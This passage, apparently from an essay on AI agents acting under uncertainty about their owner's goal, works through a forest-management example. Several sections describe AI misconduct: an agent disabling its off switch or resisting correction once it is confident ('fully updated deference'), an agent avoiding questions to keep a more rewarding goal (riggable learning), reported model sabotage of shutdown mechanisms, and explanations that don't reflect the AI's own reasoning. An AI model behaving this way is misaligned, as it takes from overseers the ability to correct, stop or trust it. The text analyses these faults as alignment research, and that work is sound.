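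The forest agent runs a much greater risk if its search finds Plantation, the single-species scheme. Plantation becomes the biomass delegates' favourite, and the random-dictator lottery gives it a 49% chance of being chosen. No trade removes it, because the other delegates can't offer the biomass delegates anything they value nearly as much. Using the anti-utopia point instead gives Plantation almost the same chance. Making Nothing the disagreement point would exclude Plantation, but it would also exclude ordinary planting.

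Bostrom's hidden majority vote removes the lottery, and Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a similar rule in which the agent takes whichever option the lottery was most likely to select. But the largest bloc then gets everything it wants whenever the delegates fail to reach a deal. With Plantation available, the forest vote is a tie between replacing the forest and planting it, so one delegate could decide it.

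The hidden vote also works only if the delegates never discover the trick. Newberry and Ord assume they won't, and suggest that a similar assumption could stop delegates from misrepresenting their preferences. In a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom also wants to rule out blackmail, but he doesn't fully specify how and has no rule for setting the agenda. Such assumptions are harmless in a thought experiment, and a program that calculates the Nash solution directly from the scores doesn't need them. They are harder to guarantee for networks trained to win votes, which is why the voting in the trolley experiments was tactical.

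Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the Nash formula treats a lottery and a real division as equally good if their expected scores match. Someone who wants to split a donation between two charities would rarely be just as happy to toss a coin and give everything to one. Like smooth ambiguity, the formula builds in caution about which theory is right but not about physical risk, so it can favour an action that is a gamble under every theory.

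### One decision or many

The result of bargaining also depends on how many decisions it covers at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between two theories. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but gives far more weight to reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless but gives far more weight to not killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, with the anti-utopia point, Jenny should toss a coin both times. If they bargain over both together, she should let the two die and fund work on extinction, which gives each theory its preferred option in the choice it weights more heavily.

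The forest agent can also avoid paralysis by bargaining over several decisions at once. Planting is worse than Nothing on the soil reading, and the second scheme that the maximin agent turned down is worse than Nothing on the diversity reading. With Nothing as the disagreement point, an agent that bargains over each scheme separately therefore rejects both. The two together are better than Nothing on every reading, so an agent that bargains over both at once accepts them. If separate parts of an agent held the vetoes, a contract between those parts could have the same effect.

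Plant suggests that the parties could trade over time in the same way. One theory's representative might give up meat at dinner in exchange for more charity work later. But Newberry and Ord argue that if the parliament votes on narrow questions one at a time, it can make a series of decisions that every delegate considers worse than some other series. It can also have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. A single vote on everything the person will ever do would avoid both problems, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide how broad each question should be.

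Averaging doesn't have this problem as long as every theory agrees that the decisions are independent. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of averaging in 2019. But in the version they published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they conclude that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

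Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping need not be arbitrary. They think the parties should bargain over the plans the person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, so she should, but nobody can settle a whole lifetime in one decision. The result for an AI agent would then depend on how far ahead it can plan. A forest agent that considers one scheme at a time would reject both schemes, while one that can plan them together would carry out both, even if the two agents had the same readings, credences and disagreement point.

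## The case for asking a person before acting

An agent that uses averaging, maximin or bargaining chooses an action while still unsure which reading of the goal its owner meant. Defenders of deference argue that the agent should ask, because the owner may know.

### Assistance games and the off switch

The main formal model of deference is the assistance game, in which a person and an agent share one utility function but only the person knows what it is. The agent's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, and unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it learns about them from what the person does.

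Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a very simple case. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, where U may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's gain from waiting is then

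Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

and deferring is worthwhile when Δ > 0. A perfectly rational person allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative. In that case, Δ is the smaller of two expected amounts: the harm that the person would prevent, and the benefit that the robot would lose by switching itself off. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action might help and might do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even if it is fairly confident in its plan. It would have no such reason if the switch went off at random, because a random shutdown carries no information about U.

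In the forest example, suppose the agent proposes planting and the owner can only allow or forbid it. The owner forbids it only if they meant soil, which has a probability of 0.02, and doing so prevents one point of harm. The expected gain from waiting for the owner's answer is therefore only 0.02 points.

### What an answer is worth in the forest

An open question is worth much more, because the agent may also decide to thin after hearing the answer. The values in the table are calculated on the assumption that the owner always answers correctly and that asking subtracts c points under every reading.

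| Policy | R1 biomass | R2 diversity | R3 soil | Credence-weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant | 6 | 5 | −1 | 5.37 | −1 |
| Ask, then take the best action | 10 − c | 5 − c | −c | 7.35 − c | −c |

The answer would raise an expected-value agent's expected score from 5.37 to 7.35, so the agent will ask as long as asking loses it no more than 1.98 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from learning whether the owner meant biomass. If the agent asked only "biomass, or something else?" and then thinned or planted accordingly, it would gain 1.96 points.

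A maximin agent will not accept any loss in order to ask. If the owner meant soil, the agent loses c to learn that it should have done nothing, so it is worse off than if it had never asked. The veto rule forbids the question for the same reason. A designer who tells an agent both to protect the worst-off reading and to ask when in doubt may have given it conflicting instructions.

The conflict doesn't arise in every case. The most that a maximin agent will pay for a perfect answer is

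minᵢ maxₐ uᵢ(a) − maxₐ minᵢ uᵢ(a),

which is the lowest score it could guarantee by knowing the reading, minus the lowest score it can guarantee without knowing. In the forest, both terms are 0. In the earlier example of two actions that scored 5 and −5 under opposite readings, they are 5 and 0, so the agent would pay up to 5. Minimax regret favours asking more strongly than averaging does. Asking has a regret of c under every reading, compared with a greatest regret of 4 for planting, so that agent would pay up to 4 points to avoid choosing blindly between the original three actions.

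A designer could remove the conflict by not counting the burden of questions as harm under any reading of the goal. The rule would then not limit how many questions the agent asks.

### Pausing to refine one's values

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives a related reason to pause before acting. It builds on I. J. Good's older result that free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility, and proves a counterpart for an agent that is unsure of its own values. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. The conflict disappears when they notice that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind.

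In the model, the agent takes its best available option and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. Refining the option in this way has strictly positive expected value under three conditions:

- The agent's current valuation of the option equals the valuation it expects, on average, to have after refining it.
- The agent thinks the two versions might differ in value.
- Refinement costs nothing.

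Suppose the forest agent distinguishes planting by hand from planting by machine. It expects one method to score 2 points above its current estimate of 5.37 and the other 2 points below, but doesn't yet know which method is better. Its average estimate is still 5.37, but once it finds out, it can choose the better method and score 7.37. If each refinement takes the same effort and is expected to gain less than the last, the agent should continue until the next expected gain isn't worth the effort.

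The theorem is about finer options that the agent can choose between. The forest agent can't choose which reading the owner meant, so the theorem doesn't put a value on asking. But refining the options can make asking unnecessary, because London and Mohseni also show that it may reveal an action that is at least as good as the alternatives on every value and better on some. For example, if planting by hand left the soil undisturbed, it might score 6, 5 and 0, which would pass the veto test.

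### Delay, scarce attention and mistaken answers

Asking is less attractive when the owner is slow to reply. If waiting for the reply would lose more than about 27% of the eventual benefit, the agent does better by planting immediately.

People also have limited time for questions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that if sending messages carries any penalty, an agent that is certain of a person's utilities will never defer, even to a perfectly rational person. The paper therefore advises people who want to keep control not to penalise an agent for asking.

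Making an agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants encourages it to ask, but makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced that value, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a robot that is too certain resists correction by a person it considers irrational, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

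The person may also answer wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ², they show that deferring is worthwhile only if

σ² · E[π′(U)] > |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the person responds reliably to the action's value, but not when the robot already has a strong case for one choice and the person often overrules it for no good reason.

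In the forest example, how often the owner can be wrong before asking stops being worthwhile depends on the question. If the owner can only allow or forbid planting, a 0.4% chance of the wrong response is enough to cancel the 0.02 gain. If the owner instead names one of the three readings of the goal and the agent always obeys, asking is worthwhile as long as the owner is wrong less than about 31% of the time. This assumes that asking itself loses no value and that a mistaken owner is equally likely to name either of the other two readings.

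An agent that treats the answer as evidence can do better on average, but it will sometimes act against what the owner said. If the agent believes the owner's error rate is 10%, hearing "soil" raises its credence in soil from 0.02 to only about 0.27. Planting still has the highest average score, so the agent plants despite the owner's clear answer. It would leave the forest alone only if it believed the error rate was below about 0.7%.

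### Questions without an answer

The owner may not have an answer, because they may never have considered which of the three quantities mattered. *The Specification Trap* argues that new preference data doesn't solve this kind of problem, because people still express their preferences in the old vocabulary. In one of its examples, an AI trained to be "transparent" learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its conclusions. The original training doesn't distinguish clear explanations from accurate ones, because the distinction didn't exist when people specified the goal.

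Other owners may care about several things without having a fixed way to weigh them. Suppose one such owner cares about biomass and diversity and must choose between thinning and planting. If they give biomass a weight of w and diversity 1 − w, they prefer thinning when w is above 7/11, or about 0.64. If w varies around that level, they will sometimes choose thinning and sometimes planting.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, published in December 2025, argues that agents must allow for incomplete preferences. When a person has to choose between options they can't rank, their changing answers look like mistakes, so an agent with no uncertainty has no reason to defer to them. The paper proposes letting people say that neither option is better, and having the agent learn several utility functions instead of one. In a simulation, an agent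 recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices of this type, up to changes that would leave the choices the same.

With this change, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning that neither acting at once nor doing nothing is clearly better. But deferring isn't necessarily the best choice, and the agent may remain undecided when the options are incomparable. The model also assumes that a person who doesn't rank the agent's proposal above the status quo will keep the status quo. An owner who cares about all three forest quantities but has no way to weigh them would therefore reject planting because of the soil. Asking would not end the paralysis, because the owner would block planting just as the agent would have.

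*The Specification Trap* makes the more basic objection that the "true utility function" an assistance game tries to estimate doesn't exist if some values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. An agent that is uncertain which utility function a person has still assumes they have one. On this view, allowing for incomplete preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent must eventually choose one action. It has to use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, and the paper argues that asking every time would not scale.

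The objection is weaker for a single decision about a forest. An owner without a settled utility function can still say "plant", and the agent can follow that as an instruction. But the value of 1.98 for an answer rests on the assumption that one reading was already correct. If the owner makes up their mind only when asked, the wording and timing of the question can affect the answer.

### An agent that gains by not asking

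An agent that can influence what it learns about its goal may have a reason to avoid asking about it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child, represented by an agent in a small grid world, who chooses between banking and medicine by asking a parent. Collecting money earns 10 points if the right career is banking, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 point if it is medicine, and each step loses 0.1 points in either case.

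The agent's learning rule gives each career a probability of one half until a parent answers, and then follows the answer. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent can predict this. Its options are as follows:

- If it asks the nearer parent and then fetches the stethoscope, it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
- If it goes straight to the money without asking, it counts half of the 10-point reward and scores 5 − 0.1 = 4.9.

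The agent takes the money. Its true score is −0.1, because the right career was medicine. Going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. The learning rule changes only when a parent speaks, so by avoiding both parents the agent can keep the more rewarding goal from being ruled out.

The same could happen in the forest. Suppose the agent can predict that the owner would say "soil", but its rule keeps the original credences until the owner says it. By the agent's own calculation, planting without asking scores 5.37, while asking and then doing nothing scores 0, so it has an incentive not to ask. An ordinary Bayesian agent wouldn't have this incentive, because predicting the answer would already have changed its credences.

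Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the goal it expects to learn. They remedy this by defining the goal as what a parent would say if the agent followed a fixed policy, whatever the agent actually does. With this change, the agent in their example fetches the stethoscope immediately. The original agent has a related fault when the parents may disagree. It asks the father because he is closer and expects to score 5.2, but it averages only 2.45 if the mother's answer is the correct one.

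The remedy requires designers to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must also define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply.

### Fully updated deference

An assistance-game agent defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Critics argue that once the agent has learned everything it can from watching and questioning people, it has no further reason to accept correction, because their objections give it no new information. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a challenge from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group.

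The value of asking in the forest falls in the same way. If the agent's credence in biomass rises to 0.99, with the rest split evenly, a perfect answer is worth only 0.04. At a credence of 1 it is worth nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their model, which is that the robot learns about the goal only from the person's use of the off switch. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

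Defenders of assistance games reply that nothing is lost if the agent has learned the right goal. For example, an owner who meant biomass but mistakenly forbids thinning loses 10 points if the agent obeys. Some add that the critics' demand is impossible to meet, since any rational learner will eventually conclude that a person who keeps contradicting the evidence is mistaken.

The danger is that the agent becomes certain of the wrong goal. Suppose the owner meant songbirds, which aren't on the agent's list of possible goals. The agent will treat every objection as evidence about biomass, diversity or soil, or as a mistake, and may become certain of one of the three while the owner is still objecting. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

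Defenders are right that the fault here lies in the list of readings and would harm any method of learning values, but critics wanted deference to protect against this fault. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* therefore asks for an agent that allows that its whole formula for learning its goal from people might be wrong, in a way that isn't "just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". The article concedes that this is hard to formalise.

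A designer can also have the agent defer regardless of how much it has left to learn. The agent could ask whenever the listed readings disagree, whatever their credences, even when the answer is worth only 0.04. This preserves the owner's say, but the agent would ask many nearly worthless questions, and its list of readings would still leave out songbirds.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no benefit from finishing a task could outweigh them. The paper cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Absolute priority suits a shutdown order because the order's meaning is relatively clear. Giving "do not kill" the same priority could stop an agent from driving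 at all, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. In the forest example, a shutdown instruction with absolute priority would let the owner stop the planting at any time, but the agent would still have to decide what "forest health" meant before the owner intervened.

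## When one reading blocks every action, and which readings get a veto

If the owner is away or has no answer, the agent must decide using its current list of readings. In the forest example, a soil reading with a credence of 0.02 is enough to stop an agent that follows maximin or the veto rule from acting. How often this happens to other agents depends on how many readings they have, how much those readings agree, and how many actions are available.

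### How quickly agreement runs out

Suppose an agent has n readings, and each has an independent one-half chance of ranking a random action above the default. All n favour the action with probability 2^−n. If the agent considers m independent actions, the chance that at least one passes the veto test is

1 − (1 − 2^−n)^m.

| Readings | Chance that a given action passes | Chance that any of 1,000 passes | Chance that any of 1,000,000 passes |
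|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | Almost certain |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 61% |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A wider search helps, but each extra reading doubles the number of actions the agent must consider. A very long search is also likely to find actions that pass only because some of their scores are wrong.

The result also depends on the assumption that each reading favours an action with probability one-half. Most random changes to a healthy forest make it worse, and if the probability is 0.3, the chance that at least one of 1,000 actions passes all ten readings is 0.6%. If the agent generates sensible proposals that each reading favours with probability 0.7, the chance that at least one of 1,000 passes is 55% even with twenty readings.

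Readings of a single goal are rarely independent. Biomass, diversity and undisturbed soil, for example, became rival readings because they used to rise and fall together. Suppose an action's gains over the default under n readings are jointly normal with mean zero, and every pair has a correlation of one half. The action then improves on the default under all n readings with probability 1/(n + 1). For twenty readings that is 1 in 21, so a search through 1,000 actions will almost always find one that does. But if the readings divide a fixed budget, so that a gain under one requires an equal loss under others, no action improves on the default under all of them, however long the agent searches. Old correlations are also least reliable for unusual actions, which a wide search is likely to find.

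In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg describes an extreme case, in which an AI takes its goal from billions of people. In one proposal, a delegate for each person bargains as if a lottery would settle the vote, but the delegates can vote only for actions that don't make things worse for anyone. Cederborg argues that any action by a powerful AI, including doing nothing, will be worse for someone in a group that large, so the delegates would have no options to vote on.

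### Combining actions and tolerating small losses

The agent needs far fewer actions if it can combine them in any proportion and their scores add up. With twenty readings, it would need about 727,000 random actions for an even chance that at least one passes every reading. If it can mix actions, it needs only twenty. The problem is then like a game in which the agent picks the mix and an opponent picks the reading used to score it. When there are as many actions as readings, and every score is drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, neither player has an advantage, so the agent has an even chance of having a mix that passes every reading.

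Mixing the two available actions fails in the forest because both harm the soil. The agent needs an extra action that makes up for the loss under the soil reading. Suppose spreading mulch scores −1 for biomass, 0 for diversity and 2 for soil. The biomass reading would veto mulching alone and the soil reading would veto planting alone, but doing both scores 5, 5 and 1, which passes under all three readings.

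Another remedy is to ignore small losses. Suppose there are twenty readings and 1,000 possible actions, with gains that are independent and normally distributed. Tolerating losses of up to half a standard deviation raises the chance of finding an acceptable action from 0.1% to 46%. In the forest, a tolerance of one point would let the agent plant. But fifty permitted plantings could take 50 points from the soil, so it is safer to limit each reading's total loss than the loss from each action.

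### Removing unlikely readings

The agent can also drop a reading. Without the soil reading, Plant's lowest score is 5, versus 0 for Nothing and −2 for Thin, so a maximin agent plants. A credence cut-off makes this automatic. As with Cohen and Hutter's β, the agent takes readings from highest credence to lowest until they cover, say, 95% of the total. Biomass and diversity cover 98%, so soil is dropped. With a cut-off of 99%, soil stays and the agent does nothing.

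If the owner did mean soil, planting loses only one point, which is worth accepting to avoid paralysis. But the agent would also plant if the loss were 1,000 points, because it now ignores the soil scores.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares two measures used in finance for this kind of problem. Value at risk at 95% is the score that an action reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least 95%. Conditional value at risk is the average score over the worst 5% of cases, so unlike value at risk, it reflects how bad those cases are. The table applies both measures to planting. Planting nothing scores 0 on every measure.

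| Measure of Plant | If its soil score is −1 | If its soil score is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −1 | −1,000 |
| Lowest score after a 95% credence cut-off | 5 | 5 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 5 | 5 |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | 2.6 | −397 |
| Credence-weighted average | 5.37 | −14.61 |

With conditional value at risk, the agent plants if the possible soil loss is below 7.5 points and refuses above that. The expected-value agent would accept a possible loss of almost 270 points.

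Brown and colleagues recommend maximising a mixture of the average and the conditional value at risk, weighted to suit the application. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Even for the car, planning only for the worst cases can produce absurd behaviour, such as never merging onto a busy highway. A planner can optimise conditional value at risk with linear programming, whereas optimising value at risk is NP-hard.

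Using value at risk can also lead an agent to accept a series of decisions that together leave every reading worse off. Suppose there are fifty equally likely readings and fifty schemes, and each scheme takes 100 points from a different reading and adds one point to all the others. Every scheme has a value at risk of 1, so the agent accepts them all, and each reading gains 49 points but loses 100. The agent would reject every scheme if it used the average or conditional value at risk, which is −39.4 for each scheme. A fixed list of protected readings would also have stopped most of the schemes.

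### One reading or many near-copies

How finely the designer divides the readings affects which ones make a credence cut-off. Suppose the designer realises that there are 25 slightly different ways to measure biomass, and splits biomass's credence of 0.49 equally among them, giving each 0.0196. Soil, at 0.02, is now more probable than any single version of biomass, so the agent adds it to the list straight after diversity, before the total reaches 95%. Soil regains its veto and the agent does nothing, although the designer has learned nothing new about soil.

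MacAskill and colleagues raise the same problem against acting on one's most probable moral theory, and it is hard to solve by redefining what counts as one theory. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggested counting two theories as one only if a person is certain they will never disagree in practice. But suppose someone gives 2% credence to utilitarianism and 1% to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If the versions disagree in a few rare cases, they still count as separate theories, and the person must follow utilitarianism even when all 98 recommend something else.

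Splitting a reading into versions with the same scores doesn't affect pure maximin, value at risk or conditional value at risk. The last two depend only on how much credence falls on each score. Near-copies with slightly different scores can still lower maximin's worst case, and under the veto rule each one is another reading that could veto an action.

### Why the readings have no common scale

All these calculations use the points stipulated for the forest. Each reading's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a designer could add a constant to all of one reading's points, or multiply them by a positive number, without changing which action is best under that reading.

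Under maximin, adding a constant to any one reading's scores can make that reading alone determine the agent's choice. Subtracting 100 points from every biomass score makes biomass the lowest score for every action, so the agent thins. Subtracting them from diversity instead makes it plant, and subtracting them from soil makes it do nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a related problem in their risk-averse planner. If the designer's encoding gives one action a score of zero under every reading, the planner chooses that action unless the alternative scores above zero under every reading. The zero is usually arbitrary, so they measured rewards against a reference point. Of the three reference points they tried, the average from training worked best, though they suspected this was because the test maps resembled the training maps.

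Adding a constant to all of one reading's scores doesn't change which action the expected-value rule chooses, but multiplying them can. If the designer multiplied the soil scores by 300, Plant's average would fall to −0.61 and the agent would do nothing, even though its credence in the soil reading is only 0.02.

| Rule | Can adding a constant to one reading change the choice? | Can multiplying one reading change it? |
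|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes |
| Expected value | No | Yes |
| Veto rule | No | No |

An agent that follows the veto rule can't weigh the size of a loss under one reading of its goal against the size of a gain under another, so even a trivial loss can block an action.

A comparison on which the readings agree may not give them a common unit, as MacAskill and colleagues show. Under both utilitarianism and prioritarianism, saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so a person might equate the value of one life under the two theories. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and prioritarianism values a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 units under utilitarianism and 1 under prioritarianism. For a 64-year-old, it is 9 and about 0.54. The exchange rate is therefore 9 to 1 at age 16 and about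 16.5 to 1 at age 64.

The same problem affects agents that infer a goal from someone's behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers an agent that watches an expert and must then act in a new environment. Many reward functions explain the expert's behaviour, and any of them still explains it when multiplied by a million. If the agent admits them all, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so minimax regret can't help it choose. Researchers avoid this by limiting rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, but Lazzati and Metelli note that it is unclear what bias this introduces. They also show that treating all rewards in that range as equally likely makes some expert policies more probable than others.

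### Range and variance normalisation

If the readings don't share a scale, the designer can impose one. Range normalisation rescales each reading's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every reading. Variance normalisation, which Ecoffet and Lehman used in variance voting, gives every reading's scores the same variance (their average squared distance from the mean).

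The forest agent still plants under either method, but soil gains influence because its scores originally spanned only one point. If biomass and diversity share the remaining credence equally, the option Nothing becomes the best choice when soil's credence reaches about 0.40 under range normalisation or 0.43 under variance normalisation, compared with 0.85 on the original scale.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalisation for moral theories that have no common scale, because they want equally probable theories to have equal influence. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on a decision, and the standard deviation of a theory's scores measures how far it is from that. They illustrate the weakness of range normalisation with Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer by telling a lie. She gives 99% credence to a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome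 is 10 billion people in agony, and 1% to an absolutist theory that classes nearly every action as either permissible or forbidden. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad as the worst outcome under utilitarianism, which implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were one in 100 million.

Variance normalisation shrinks the absolutist theory's range because so many of its scores lie at the extremes. It stretches the range of a theory with one rare extreme. Cederborg imagines Bob, one of billions of people whose utility functions an AI normalises by variance and then adds together. Bob gives the maximum utility to exactly one outcome and the minimum to all others. If there are N equally weighted outcomes, normalisation puts Bob's favourite about √N standard deviations above the rest. For someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half, the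 gap is 2. Bob can therefore outvote about √N/2 such people, which is 50 billion if there are 10²² outcomes. He gets his way even if everyone else considers his favourite the worst outcome. Under range normalisation, Bob would have no more influence than anyone else.

Cederborg thinks this problem is specific to an AI that combines many people's wishes. A person weighing moral theories considers only a few actions, and one theory seldom favors an action because another ranks it low. An agent with several readings of one goal is somewhere in between, because its readings don't oppose each other in this way but a strong search can give it a very large number of options. Suppose one reading, with a credence of 0.02, is that the owner wants the forest to match an old photograph exactly. If only one option achieves this, and the other readings rank that option among the bad half, the agent will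 still choose it once there are about 9,600 options.

Variance also depends on how the agent counts its options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. If the decision maker splits one option into two equivalent versions, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence when the decision maker normalises again. MacAskill and colleagues remove this effect by giving each option a size, so that the two versions share the size of the original, but the designer then has to choose the sizes.

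### Tiny credences and vast stakes

An unlikely reading can determine the agent's choice under maximin if it gives an action a low enough score, and under the expected-value rule if its scores are large enough. Suppose the forest agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the reading that health means the number of insects, with one point per insect. Flooding the forest would breed 10 billion mosquitoes, which adds 10,000 points to the expected score of flooding. The agent would then flood the forest even if flooding scored −1,000 under each of the other three readings.

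*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines this fault formally and proves that both averaging and maximin have it. A rule is fanatical in the extreme sense if, for any set of theories and actions, adding theories with an arbitrarily small total credence can determine the whole ranking. An added theory can do this under averaging if its scores for different actions differ enough, and under maximin if its scores are low enough.

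They propose two alternatives. The first is a trimmed mean, which drops the theories that score an action highest and lowest, up to a total credence of k at each end, so that theories with a combined credence of k or less can't control the result. The second is to choose the action with the highest credence-weighted median score, which no minority of theories can control.

If the forest agent had only the original three actions, both the median and the trimmed mean would make it plant. They would still do so if the soil loss were 1,000 points (with k at 0.05 for the trimmed mean), so, like a credence cut-off, they can ignore a severe loss under an unlikely reading. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the median, which is that a theory with more than half the credence determines the choice by itself. If biomass had a credence of 0.51, the agent would choose Plantation, the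 single-species scheme, despite its score of −900 for diversity. Trimming 5% doesn't exclude Plantation even at the original credences, because its extreme scores come from the two likeliest readings.

Normalisation offers more direct protection, since it prevents a reading from outweighing the others merely because it counts insects one by one. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that normalisation also makes the decision maker insensitive to real differences in stakes. In the forest example, with the agent's three original actions and thinning taking one point from the soil, planting has a normalised soil score of −2.12 whether it takes one point or 1,000. The agent therefore plants in both cases.

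A designer could instead cap every reading's scores between −B and B. A reading with credence p can then change the difference between two actions' averages by at most 2pB. With a cap of 1,000, the insect reading could change the difference by only 0.002 points, while the soil reading could still change it by 40, enough to stop the planting if the danger were serious. Baker argues that caps don't solve the problem for moral uncertainty, because some credible moral theories have no upper limit on value and a person can't honestly rule them out. This objection is weaker for an agent whose designer writes the list of readings, though capping an unlimited goal changes the goal somewhat.

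Caps have a cost even when the designer is free to impose them. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all. The paper proves that any theory of such choices has one of three faults:

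- It is reckless, giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid, sometimes refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

An expected-value agent with capped scores is timid. Near the cap, it will turn down almost any further gain to avoid a slight risk. Its best choice can also depend on things it can't affect. If the cap applied to the total biomass of all the owner's forests, the amount growing in a distant forest could determine whether planting here was worth the risk. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines this kind of dependence as one of two recent arguments for accepting fanaticism. The dependence is odd but tolerable in an agent that manages one forest, and more serious in an agent whose actions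 have very large effects.

Other writers would limit the use of averaging itself. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a test called stochastic dominance, which requires an action only if it has at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every possible level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. The test is meant to justify averaging in ordinary cases, but not for tiny chances of astronomical gains. In the forest example, the test alone can't decide between planting and Nothing, because planting has a better chance of reaching 5 points but a worse chance of staying at 0 or above. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that people can set the theory aside when it leads to paradox. A person can do that case by case, but a designer would have to specify in advance when the agent should stop averaging.

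Infinite scores cause a different kind of paralysis. If an agent has any credence in a reading that scores an action at plus infinity, and any in another that scores it at minus infinity, the action's average score is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks" their rule, but reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, and that the best solution there will probably work for moral theories too. Baker doubts that the available solutions will work for moral theories.

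A reading under which options can't be compared can also stop an averaging agent from acting. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism, under which saving a hundred lives is worth a million times as much as curing a headache. They give the other 0.01% to a theory under which benefits to different people can't be compared. One way to handle that theory is to consider every set of numbers consistent with it, and to prefer an action only if it has the higher average under all of them. But some of those sets give curing the headache a trillion points and saving the lives one point, so the person can't rank saving the lives above curing the headache. MacAskill and colleagues would normalise the variance of each set first, which prevents such numbers from outweighing everything else.

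Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests scoring an option by how much people would want it if they supposed a theory to be true, instead of by the value the theory assigns to it. This method suits readings of a single owner's goal better than most alternatives do, because one person can answer for every reading. The designer could ask the owner in advance how much they would pay to prevent a point of soil damage if soil were what they meant, and then ask the same about biomass and diversity. The answers would put the three readings on one scale and show whether the owner cares enough about a point of soil for a credence of 0.02 to matter.

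## How the choice of default decides the outcome

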